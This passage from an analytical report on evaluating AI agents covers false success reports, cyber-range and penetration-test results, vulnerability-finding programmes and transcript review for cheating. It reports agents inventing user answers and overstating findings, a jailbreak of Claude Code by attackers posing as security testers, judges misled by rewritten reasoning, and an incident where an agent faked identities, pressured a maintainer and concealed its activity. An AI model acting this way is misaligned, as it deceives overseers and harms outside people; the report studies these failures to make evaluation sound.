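Advani's rate falls by a factor of nearly six when calculated over all runs instead of only failed runs. Transluce's SWE-chat rate falls by a factor of 19 when only severe overselling is counted. The type of work matters too, since the same judge and definition gave 34.7% for SWE-chat and 5.7% for Transluce's own sessions, although the models may also have differed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which inspired both Transluce's study and the one by Smyth and colleagues, suggests that such problems are more common on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

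Transluce's 1.8% may also be too low. A second model reviewed the cases the judge marked severe and could reject them, but it did not look for severe cases the judge had missed. Transluce also found it hard to detect misleading omissions, which make up a third of the misleading reports Smyth and colleagues counted.

### When one agent relies on another's report

In one SWE-chat session, an agent tried to ask the user sixteen questions through a broken tool. When it received no answers, it invented them and recorded them in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The user noticed only because nobody had asked them anything. Another agent could then have used the false answers as premises for its own work instead of merely repeating them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls this "adoption".

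An example with invented numbers shows how accepting another agent's false report affects a success rate. Agent A must copy a company's customer records to a new database, and agent B must then switch the website over to it. In 100 such jobs, A succeeds in 70, admits failure in 12 and falsely claims success in 18. B starts work on the 88 jobs that A reported as successful. Of the 70 with a complete database, B finishes 56, admits failure in 7 and falsely claims success in 7. Of the 18 with an incomplete database, B notices the problem in 6 but switches the website over and reports success in the other 12.

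The pair reports success in 56 + 7 + 12 = 75 jobs, but only 56 succeeded. A program that compares the old and new databases before B starts would catch all 18 of A's false claims. A similar check on the website would catch B's false claims.

| | No check | Check after A | Check after A and after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs B starts with an incomplete database | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Jobs reported as successful | 75 | 63 | 56 |
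| Jobs that really succeed | 56 | 56 | 56 |

The checks bring the reported rate down to the realised rate and stop B from connecting the website to an incomplete database. They raise the realised rate only if somebody acts on the result. Suppose A retries every job it is known to have failed and succeeds in half of them. With a check, A retries all 30 failures and gives B another 15 complete databases. This leads to about 12 more successes for the pair, for a total of 68. Without a check, A retries only the 12 failures it admitted, and the total is about 61.

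A check supports an agent's report of success only if it examines the right thing. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported its fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the check had tested an older version of the software.

It is uncertain how often B would notice A's error in practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) points out that an agent may reject, revise or adopt misleading information, so the outcome depends on the agents and how they are connected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error and its visible symptom. Because the sample included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents catch an error in time.

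### From ordinary tasks to adversarial ones

The rates of false success and overclaiming in this section come from ordinary tasks with no opponent. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) also tested agents without an opponent in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes. They gave three agents twelve routine jobs, such as processing refunds, and found mismatches between what the agents claimed and what they did.

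The formula above shows why a low success rate makes an agent's claims less trustworthy, though the percentages may not hold for attacks. If an attacking agent succeeded in 5% of its runs and claimed success in 36% of its failures, the rate on τ²-bench, 87% of its claims would be false. These false claims would not change the reported success rate in a flag exercise, because the grader checks only the flag. They matter more when the agent's output is a list of weaknesses or a claim to have gained access, as in a real intrusion campaign in which an agent exaggerated its findings.

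When an agent is the target of an attack, its false reports can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. A hijacked agent might send out a private file and tell the user only that it has summarised their email. A grader that read only this message would record a failed attack. If the agent claimed to have sent the file but had not, the same grader would record a successful attack. So the evaluator has to check whether the file was sent.

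Judges may also do worse against an opponent than on ordinary tasks, because an opponent can write an account to mislead them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning in 800 runs on web tasks but left the actions and their results unchanged. This raised the judges' false positive rates by up to 90%, and invented signs of progress misled them more than changes of style. In a smaller test, Advani had a model rewrite admissions of failure as confident claims of success, and two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

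## From test scores to results against real targets

A 45% success rate in the flag exercise can be correct and still be a poor guide to what the agent would do on a company's network. The exercise guarantees that a flag exists and can be reached. A real network may have thousands of irrelevant machines, and an attacker may spend days on ones with no useful weakness. Staff and automatic tools also respond to suspicious activity, so an intruder who sets off an alarm can lose all access. Tests usually don't penalize an agent for conspicuous activity. On a real network, the attacker also has to try a stolen password to find out whether it works, because no grader confirms it.

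These differences mostly make real targets harder, but a real attacker also has advantages. The attacker can take weeks, pick the weakest of many victims, deceive employees and spend more than any evaluator would. A valid test score can therefore be higher or lower than the agent's success rate against real targets.

### The ladder of realism

Evaluators can approach real conditions in stages, but they lose some control at each one.

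| Stage | What the agent faces | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Single puzzle | One planted weakness, with a flag behind it | A chain of steps, other machines, defenders |
| Simulated network | Many planted weaknesses that the agent must use in order | Defenders, real users, real clutter |
| Real software in a laboratory | Code that nobody weakened for the test | A working organisation around the software |
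| Live network, with permission | Real machines, users and mistakes | Staff who react as they would to a criminal |
| Uninvited attack | Everything | Fixed conditions, a full record, a count of failures |

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a trade-off between repeatable tests and realistic ones. Tests with known solutions are repeatable, but they cover only weaknesses that somebody planted or documented. Agents can instead search real systems for new flaws, but the results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the operator and luck. Once a flaw is public, finding it again no longer proves much. FrontierCyber tries to occupy the middle stage by testing agents on a real system under fixed conditions for every run.

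### Simulated networks

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

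An agent that scores well on separate puzzles can still have a low chance of completing an attack that needs several successes in a row. If five of the 32 steps were as hard as an expert puzzle, and the agent had one independent chance at each, a 73% success rate per step would give it a 21% chance of completing all five. To finish all 32 steps 30% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step more than 96% of the time. In practice, an agent can retry a step until its budget runs out, which is one reason larger budgets help.

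By May, AISI had access to a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. The 95% interval is 11% to 60% for three successes and 31% to 83% for six, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least this much about 18% of the time. AISI's second range (its term for a simulated network), Cooling Tower, models industrial equipment. It provides better evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before and the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

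Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and they don't penalize an agent for actions that would trigger an alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI still listed the same gaps in its ranges.

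Even a fairly inattentive defender could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose that at each of the 32 steps, the defender has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and removing it. The intruder would then get through all the steps unnoticed only 19% of the time, so a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 10% chance per step, it would fall to 2%. These detection chances are invented, and the real ones are hard to guess from the ranges, because an agent that isn't penalized for being noisy has no reason to be quiet.

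Token limits, by contrast, can make the results understate what models can do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit. On its set of shorter tasks, it allows only 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks every time under that cap, and it solved the sixth every time when the cap was removed. If AISI removed the cap for the whole set, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities.

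AISI has also tried models on a defended system of its own. During a two-week sprint, its staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their research platform. They found several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Because staff and models worked together, with the owner's cooperation, the exercise does not give a success rate for an agent attacking alone.

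### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is a field study that provides the best direct comparison of agents with people. The researchers asked ten penetration testers, specialists whom organisations pay to attack them and report what they find, to search a university's computer science networks for at least ten hours each. The networks had about 8,000 machines. The researchers gave the same job to several existing agents and to ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, in which a supervising model directs any number of helper agents and another component checks findings before submission. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several supervising models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of each version's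 work.

Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty. The counts of valid reports in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | 71 in total | 69 | 25.4 to 111.4 each |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
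| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. That rank depends on the scoring rule, since two professionals had more valid findings. It also comes from a single run, and Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for statistical tests. Three other agents found nothing. Two of them refused the task and one stalled early.

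Of the agents' 41 reports, 14 were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this at once. The scoring formula adds points for each vulnerability and deducts none for false reports, which favours testers who submit doubtful findings.

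Cybench scores did not predict these results well. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university's network, the same two combinations scored 53.2 and 19.4. Claude Sonnet 4 in CyAgent scored only 35% on Cybench, but it did slightly better than GPT-5 in CyAgent on the network. ARTEMIS manages long searches, which helps little on short puzzles, so Cybench could not have shown its value.

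The researchers also investigated why ARTEMIS had missed four weaknesses that people found. They reran the GPT-5 version with five levels of hints, once per level for each weakness. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, and one when told only which machine to examine. It found every weakness at some hint level, so the main obstacle seems to have been noticing the weaknesses rather than exploiting them. Benchmarks that describe the weakness in advance remove that obstacle.

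Running ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with several models, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional. Over ten hours, that comes to roughly $30 per valid finding with GPT-5 and $66 with several models. The ARTEMIS figures cover only the use of the models, not the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout or of whoever checked their reports. If checking took an hour of a professional's time per report, the 11 reports from the GPT-5 version would cost $660 to check, compared with $182 to produce.

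The network was live, but its defence was not realistic, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. This helped the professionals as well as the agents, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects estimates of what either could do to an unprepared target. The time limit may have mattered more for the comparison, since most penetration tests last one to two weeks.

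### When maintainers check the findings

Bug-finding programmes provide more evidence than a ten-hour study, and the people who maintain the software know it well enough to judge each report. In May 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, received a report produced with Mythos Preview that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

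A larger batch followed in November, when Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and the last described the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the weakness it was meant to remove. The success rate is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label too many faults as vulnerabilities. He adds that curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% somewhat.

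Flaws may be easier to find in other projects than in curl, which many people and programs have already examined. Broader figures come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. In May 2026, Anthropic said that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical severity. They judged 90.6% of them valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Six independent security firms reviewed most of the findings and Anthropic reviewed a small number, so these figures don't show how many the software's maintainers would accept.

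There is much less evidence from maintainers. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's dashboard for 22 May, which listed 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic had not released the details. However, patches take time, so a report of an unpatched vulnerability may still be correct.

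By September, Anthropic claimed a true-positive rate of 91.4%. Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, published by a company that sells vulnerability data, and found 2,736 entries out of 26,153 claimed findings. Developers had fixed 202 of these, and 245 were marked as withdrawn. Garrity doubts the 91.4% because withdrawals outnumber fixes. But withdrawing a report is quicker than fixing a fault, so the first cases to close may include too many bad ones. If every withdrawn entry was a false report, these make up 9% of the ledger so far, which is just about compatible with Anthropic's claim. The ledger will stay compatible with the claim only if nearly all of the 2,287 open entries prove valid, and most of the claimed findings have not yet been entered.

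The ledger provides better evidence about severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 findings as patched while the ledger listed 202 as fixed, a discrepancy that outsiders can't resolve.

Counting confirmed findings also doesn't separate a model's skill from the money spent on using it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos Preview was an advance in exploiting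 known weaknesses, where benchmarks put it about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

Forecasting tournaments and trading competitions avoid disputes over confirmation because later events settle the result, but luck also affects who wins. Suppose a trading agent beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points. It would finish ahead of the market in about 57% of three-month contests, compared with 50% for an agent with the same variation but no skill. Showing with 95% confidence that its average gain over the market was above zero would take about 35 years of results.

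### The GTG-1002 campaign

Real attacks include everything that tests leave out, but outsiders seldom see the full record. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators tricked Claude Code into helping them by claiming to be security firms doing defensive tests. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

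If a handful means three to five, the operators succeeded against 10% to 17% of their targets. This rate can't be compared with AISI's 30% or 60% because the operators chose their targets, could try each one many times and had to break in from outside, while AISI's agents started inside the network. Anthropic also stopped the campaign, which may have saved some of the targets.

The report's most quoted figure is that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures autonomy, not success, and it depends on what counts as work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Measured by time, Claude did 86% to 99% of that job, but the person made the decision to attack. People also chose the targets and which data to take.

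Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An evaluator who relied on Claude's own account would have overestimated the damage, just as one would overestimate success in ordinary tasks when agents falsely report it. This admission is more believable than the rest of the report because a company has little to gain from saying that its product fabricates results.

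Outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation was. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, and Dan Tentler, founder of Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get results from the models that nobody else could. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes both men. Tentler made his comments in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). These objections rest on other people's experience with the models rather than on evidence about this campaign.

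More seriously, Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont made this criticism in heise's article, and The Stack reported a similar one from another security consultant. Without such traces or named victims, outsiders could not confirm the number of targets, the number of intrusions or the share of the work that Claude did. MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods lists the campaign with about 30 targets and describes the attacker's link to China as "likely". The entry adds little support for the figures because it is not an independent investigation.

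Anthropic has since reported faster attacks. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a breach in which agents did nearly all of the work and the attackers obtained more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. If that account is accurate, agents can now do considerable damage outside a laboratory. It doesn't include a success rate, because nobody has counted the failed attacks. The same report says another group found more than a dozen "possible" new flaws in a month, but the experience of curl's maintainers suggests that these shouldn't be counted until they are confirmed.

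### When agents in tests reach real people

Accidents during testing provide some evidence that tests understate what agents can do. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two ranges with seven models and had given the agents open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

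In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The simulated networks had no real employees to deceive, so the number of completed steps doesn't measure this kind of persistence or persuasion. An evaluator who looked only at those counts would underestimate the range of methods the model might use.

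But the attempt failed because the maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment. Both people acted as defenders, which AISI's ranges lack, and AISI found no resulting harm. The incident is therefore good evidence of what the model would attempt but weaker evidence of what it could achieve. The Hugging Face incident the same month is stronger evidence of ability, because the agents there broke into a real company's systems.

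AISI's test conditions were also unusual. It had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous use, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules. But some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so the 21% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would knowingly attack outsiders. AISI discovered the activity when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it missed.

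## Checking results by reading the transcripts

A transcript can show why a run got its grade. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity exercises, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. About 30% of one model's transcripts consisted almost entirely of variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered this text in the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader counted these refusals as ordinary failures.

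Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. If each were 10,000 words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two working years, to read them all. Evaluators therefore use language models to screen all the transcripts and have people read a sample.

### Choosing a question and completing the records

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for transcript review:

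1. Decide which claim the review should test.
2. Confirm that the records contain everything the test requires.
3. Write rules for labelling the transcripts, and check the labels against human judgement.
4. Measure how the labels relate to the grades.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, breaks log analysis into smaller steps.

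The kind of error that matters most depends on what the evaluator is claiming. To show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, an evaluator needs only a few confirmed cases, and people can easily discard false alarms. To correct a success rate, the evaluator has to control both false alarms and missed cases, because they bias the rate in opposite directions.

To decide whether an agent cheated, a reviewer needs all the instructions the agent received, including any that the scaffold added. The record should also contain the grader's input, rules and decision. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs from their example database, but an evaluator who wants to correct a success rate should keep such runs.

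People should read some transcripts before anyone writes the labelling rules. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, failures close to a limit, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reading these transcripts is a good way to find problems, but it can't show how common they are because the sample isn't random.

In their own example, they wanted to know whether refusals had lowered scores on Cybench. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they drafted four categories: a genuine attempt, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal. They later widened the third category to include agents that gave up and called the exercise unsolvable.

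### Screening with language models

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the tool CAISI used to count cases of cheating on Cybench and other benchmarks. Several language models review each transcript, along with the run's score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The list includes examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and an "other" category for anything new. For each suspected case, a reviewing model gives its reasons, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI counted the cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

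While developing the tool, CAISI began with reviewer models that flagged too much, such as every internet search or every success that differed from the expected solution. People can reject a false alarm after reading it, but they may never see a case that the models missed. Disagreements between the models helped CAISI find unclear rules. Giving the models the intended solutions made them much more reliable on capture-the-flag exercises, where designers hide flags in so many ways that a legitimate solution can look like a shortcut.

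Evaluators can combine automated and human checks. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), which tested agents that write programs for solving logic problems, began with a keyword search for commands that might use the internet. A language model then read the transcripts with the search results, and a second model judged the flagged runs. People reviewed every run labelled as cheating and spot-checked several of the others.

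### Checking the screen against people

The human check should include transcripts from every category, especially those the screen didn't flag. Reviewers should preferably not know how the screen classified them. They also need transcripts that weren't used to write the screen's rules, since a screen will look better on the examples used to write its rules.

Two people may judge the same run differently even when they follow written rules. Two annotators independently labelled 120 runs for *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of 2,160 runs on τ²-bench. They then recalibrated, rejudged compliance with the company's policy, and settled the remaining disagreements together. The published data include their original labels, so readers can see how often they agreed before discussing the cases.

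A screen's accuracy depends heavily on what it is meant to detect. In Dubois and colleagues' refusal example, the screen's choice among the four categories matched the human label 99.0% of the time. However, refusals are fairly easy to spot, and only one researcher supplied the labels. By contrast, *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a test on 569 records of agents' interactions in which the best model judged safety risks correctly only 74.42% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a screen that detects refusals well will also detect cheating, and should check the screen again whenever its underlying model changes.

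### Correcting the success rate

Suppose an agent makes 200 runs and the grader passes 60, for a reported rate of 30%. Reviewers pick 30 of the 60 successes at random and find that 6 are illegitimate, for example because the agent copied the flag from a walkthrough. If the same share of all 60 is illegitimate, 12 successes should not count, and

corrected rate = 30% × (1 − 6/30) = 24%

The 95% Wilson interval for the illegitimate share is 9.5% to 37%, which gives a corrected rate of about 19% to 27%. This calculation treats the 30 transcripts as a sample from an unlimited supply, but the reviewers have read half of the successes, so the exact range for these 200 runs is slightly narrower, 20% to 26.5%. The range for the agent's underlying success rate is wider, about 17% to 31%, because the 200 runs are also a sample.

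Screening the transcripts with a language model first can make the same amount of reading more informative. Suppose the model flags 12 of the 60 successes. People read all 12 and confirm 9 as illegitimate, then read a random 18 of the 48 unflagged successes and find one more. If the unread successes are illegitimate at the same rate as those 18, the model missed about 2.7 cases, so about 11.7 successes are illegitimate and the corrected rate is again 24%. The exact range is now 20% to 25%. An evaluator who read only the flagged runs would have reported 25.5%, without knowing how many cases the model had missed.

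Neither calculation accounts for successful runs that the grader marked as failures. If one in ten of the 140 recorded failures was actually a success, the corrected rate would rise by seven points to 31%, above the original figure. Reading 30 of the failures and finding no errors would reduce this uncertainty, but at 95% confidence as many as 11 of the 140 could still be successes, which would add 5.5 points.

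The calculations also assume that the reviewers were right. If they overlooked a quarter of the illegitimate successes in the random sample, the true number was eight rather than six, and the corrected rate would be 22%. The ranges are too narrow if the illegitimate runs share a cause. If all six came from one faulty exercise, the evaluator should inspect every run of that exercise instead of assuming that the problem is equally common elsewhere.

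The evaluator also has to compare the labels with the grades, as the fourth principle requires, because only successful shortcuts inflate the rate.

### The airline benchmark

In their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Leaving those tasks out raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, the largest correction in the study.

The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks on which more capable agents did worse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed failed runs. They could attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the airline's policy and reasonably carried out the customer's instructions, and a fault in the task best explained the failure. People then checked each task by hand.

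In nine tasks, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database, tool or grading errors, including a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that these faults lowered measured performance by nearly 50%. Their averages imply that agents solved only 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. The conclusion assumes that, without the faults, agents would have done as well on these tasks as on the sound ones. If some of the faulty tasks are also unusually hard, the faults lowered performance less than the comparison suggests.

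The language models flagged most of the faulty tasks but also many sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that people judged faulty, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. An evaluator who accepted GPT-5's judgement would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. The models may also have missed more faults than these figures suggest, because the people had the models' findings when they decided which tasks were faulty. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human labels on 40 of the 50 tasks, nearly as many as the 41 on which Amazon's reviewers agreed, so some of the disagreement is probably because some tasks are hard to judge.

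### When another agent plays the other side

In at least three of the ambiguous tasks, the agent being tested failed because the simulated customer made a mistake. The customer booked a new flight, confused the direction of a flight, or cancelled a reservation when it should have asked for a travel certificate.

Such errors can lower a measure like pass^5 much more than they lower the single-run pass rate. Suppose the simulated customer makes a mistake in 10% of runs, at random, and each mistake causes a failure. A perfect agent would pass 90% of single runs, but it would pass all five runs of a task only 59% of the time, so its pass^5 would be 59%. If the same number of mistakes instead affected every run of one-tenth of the tasks, its pass^5 would be 90%. The evaluator has to read both sides of the conversation to find out which pattern applies.

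The same problem can occur in any test where another agent plays the customer, attacker, teammate or opponent. If a simulated attacker refuses to attack or forgets its goal, the defender appears more secure than it is. In a game, an agent may win because its opponent's software crashed.

The transcript should therefore include the other agent's instructions and actions, and reviewers should judge separately whether that agent performed its role correctly. The evaluator can then report how often it did, and rerun the tasks where it failed to with a corrected or scripted partner. Discarding those runs may bias the results, because the tested agent can influence its partner's mistakes. For example, an agent that asks more questions gives a simulated customer more chances to answer wrongly.

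### Planting right and wrong answers

A transcript may show that an agent opened a page containing the answer, but not whether the agent would have succeeded without it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) addresses this with AcquaBench, a controlled audit of where success comes from. Its main test uses 135 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

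Each model answered every question under three conditions. In the first, it had only the benchmark's own material. In the second, a source also stated the right answer. In the third, the same source stated a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. The models reached the sources in four ways, such as through a search tool or messages from a helper agent. Each model completed a total of 540 runs in each condition.

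| Model | No answer planted | Right answer planted | Wrong answer planted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

The extra source raised the success rate when the planted answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. Success rates were 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one, and the smallest difference has a 95% interval of 13.5 to 24.8 points. This shows that success depended on the planted answer being correct. If the source had helped only by giving the agent more to read, the wrong answer should have helped about as much as the right one.

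The difference in success rates between planting the right answer and planting the wrong one overstates how much a leak would inflate results, because it combines the benefit of the right answer with the harm from the wrong one. The right answer raised success rates by 11.3 to 18.0 points compared with no planted answer, and the wrong answer lowered them by 7 to 8. A leak can also hide a difference between models. The larger Qwen model scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller one without a planted answer, but 0.6 points lower when both had the right answer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

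Luo and Peng also tested a simple detector, which rated a run as more suspicious when a single source covered both the question and the agent's answer. It worked well in the main test, with AUROC scores of 0.93 to 0.97 for distinguishing honest successes from runs rescued by the planted answer. The researchers then split the answer between two sources. One said that a film was dedicated to somebody identified only by a code, and the other gave the name the code stood for. In this version, the right answer still beat the wrong one by 11.8 and 14.6 points for the two models tested, but the detector's scores fell to 0.38 and 0.14, meaning that it tended to rate the honest successes as more suspicious than the rescued runs.

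The two-source test had only 36 questions, and all the models were small, so the effects may be larger or smaller in stronger agents. AcquaBench also doesn't show how often agents find leaked answers in ordinary tests. But an evaluator could use its method in the flag exercise by planting a walkthrough with a false flag. An agent that submitted that flag would reveal that it had copied the answer.

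### When a correct label misleads

A detector can apply its rule correctly and still mislead readers. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. In one typical case, the calculator returns 29 instead of 30, and the agent continues with 30 without repeating the calculation. A detector that looks for the wrong number correctly finds that the error did not spread. Another looks for repeated calculations and correctly finds none, but someone who saw only that result might conclude that the agent had trusted the calculator.

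In 10% to 85% of the errors whose effects the researchers could trace, depending on the model, agents replaced the wrong number without repeating a calculation or leaving a visible comment. The detector for repeated calculations also made mistakes, mostly by counting agents stuck in a loop as checking their work.

That detector agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs, or 83%. A detector that always answered "no" would have agreed on 93%, because the reviewer had found no checking in 75 of the 81. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.29. Two other people then labelled 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing the detector's results, and the kappa between them was also 0.29. Whether an agent "checked" a result may be too vague a question for people or programs to answer consistently.

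The study also shows how comparing transcripts can exaggerate the effect of an event. For one model, nemotron-3-ultra, the success rate was about 26 points lower in runs with a calculator error than in runs without one. But struggling agents use the calculator more, so they encounter more errors. When the researchers compared runs by whether the first calculation was wrong, which was random, the difference was only 8.4 points. The same bias can affect any comparison between runs with and without a certain event, because longer runs give the event more chances to occur.

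Some apparent failures came from the software that ran the models. In a chemistry test, a server returned many of gpt-oss-20b's tool requests as plain text, so the tools never ran. Counting those runs as failures gives the model a success rate of 52%, compared with 97% for the runs that the server handled correctly. Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing every automatic label with the evidence for it and any correction by a person, and stating whether the question applied to that run and whether something cut the run short.

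### Missing reasoning, secrecy and cost

Transcripts don't always include the model's reasoning, as in AISI's study of cheating. In AISI's review of cybersecurity transcripts, one model left more than 75% of its comments between actions empty. Reviewers can often still see from an agent's commands that it copied a flag, which is enough to correct the success rate. But without the reasoning, they have a much harder time telling whether the agent understood that copying was forbidden.

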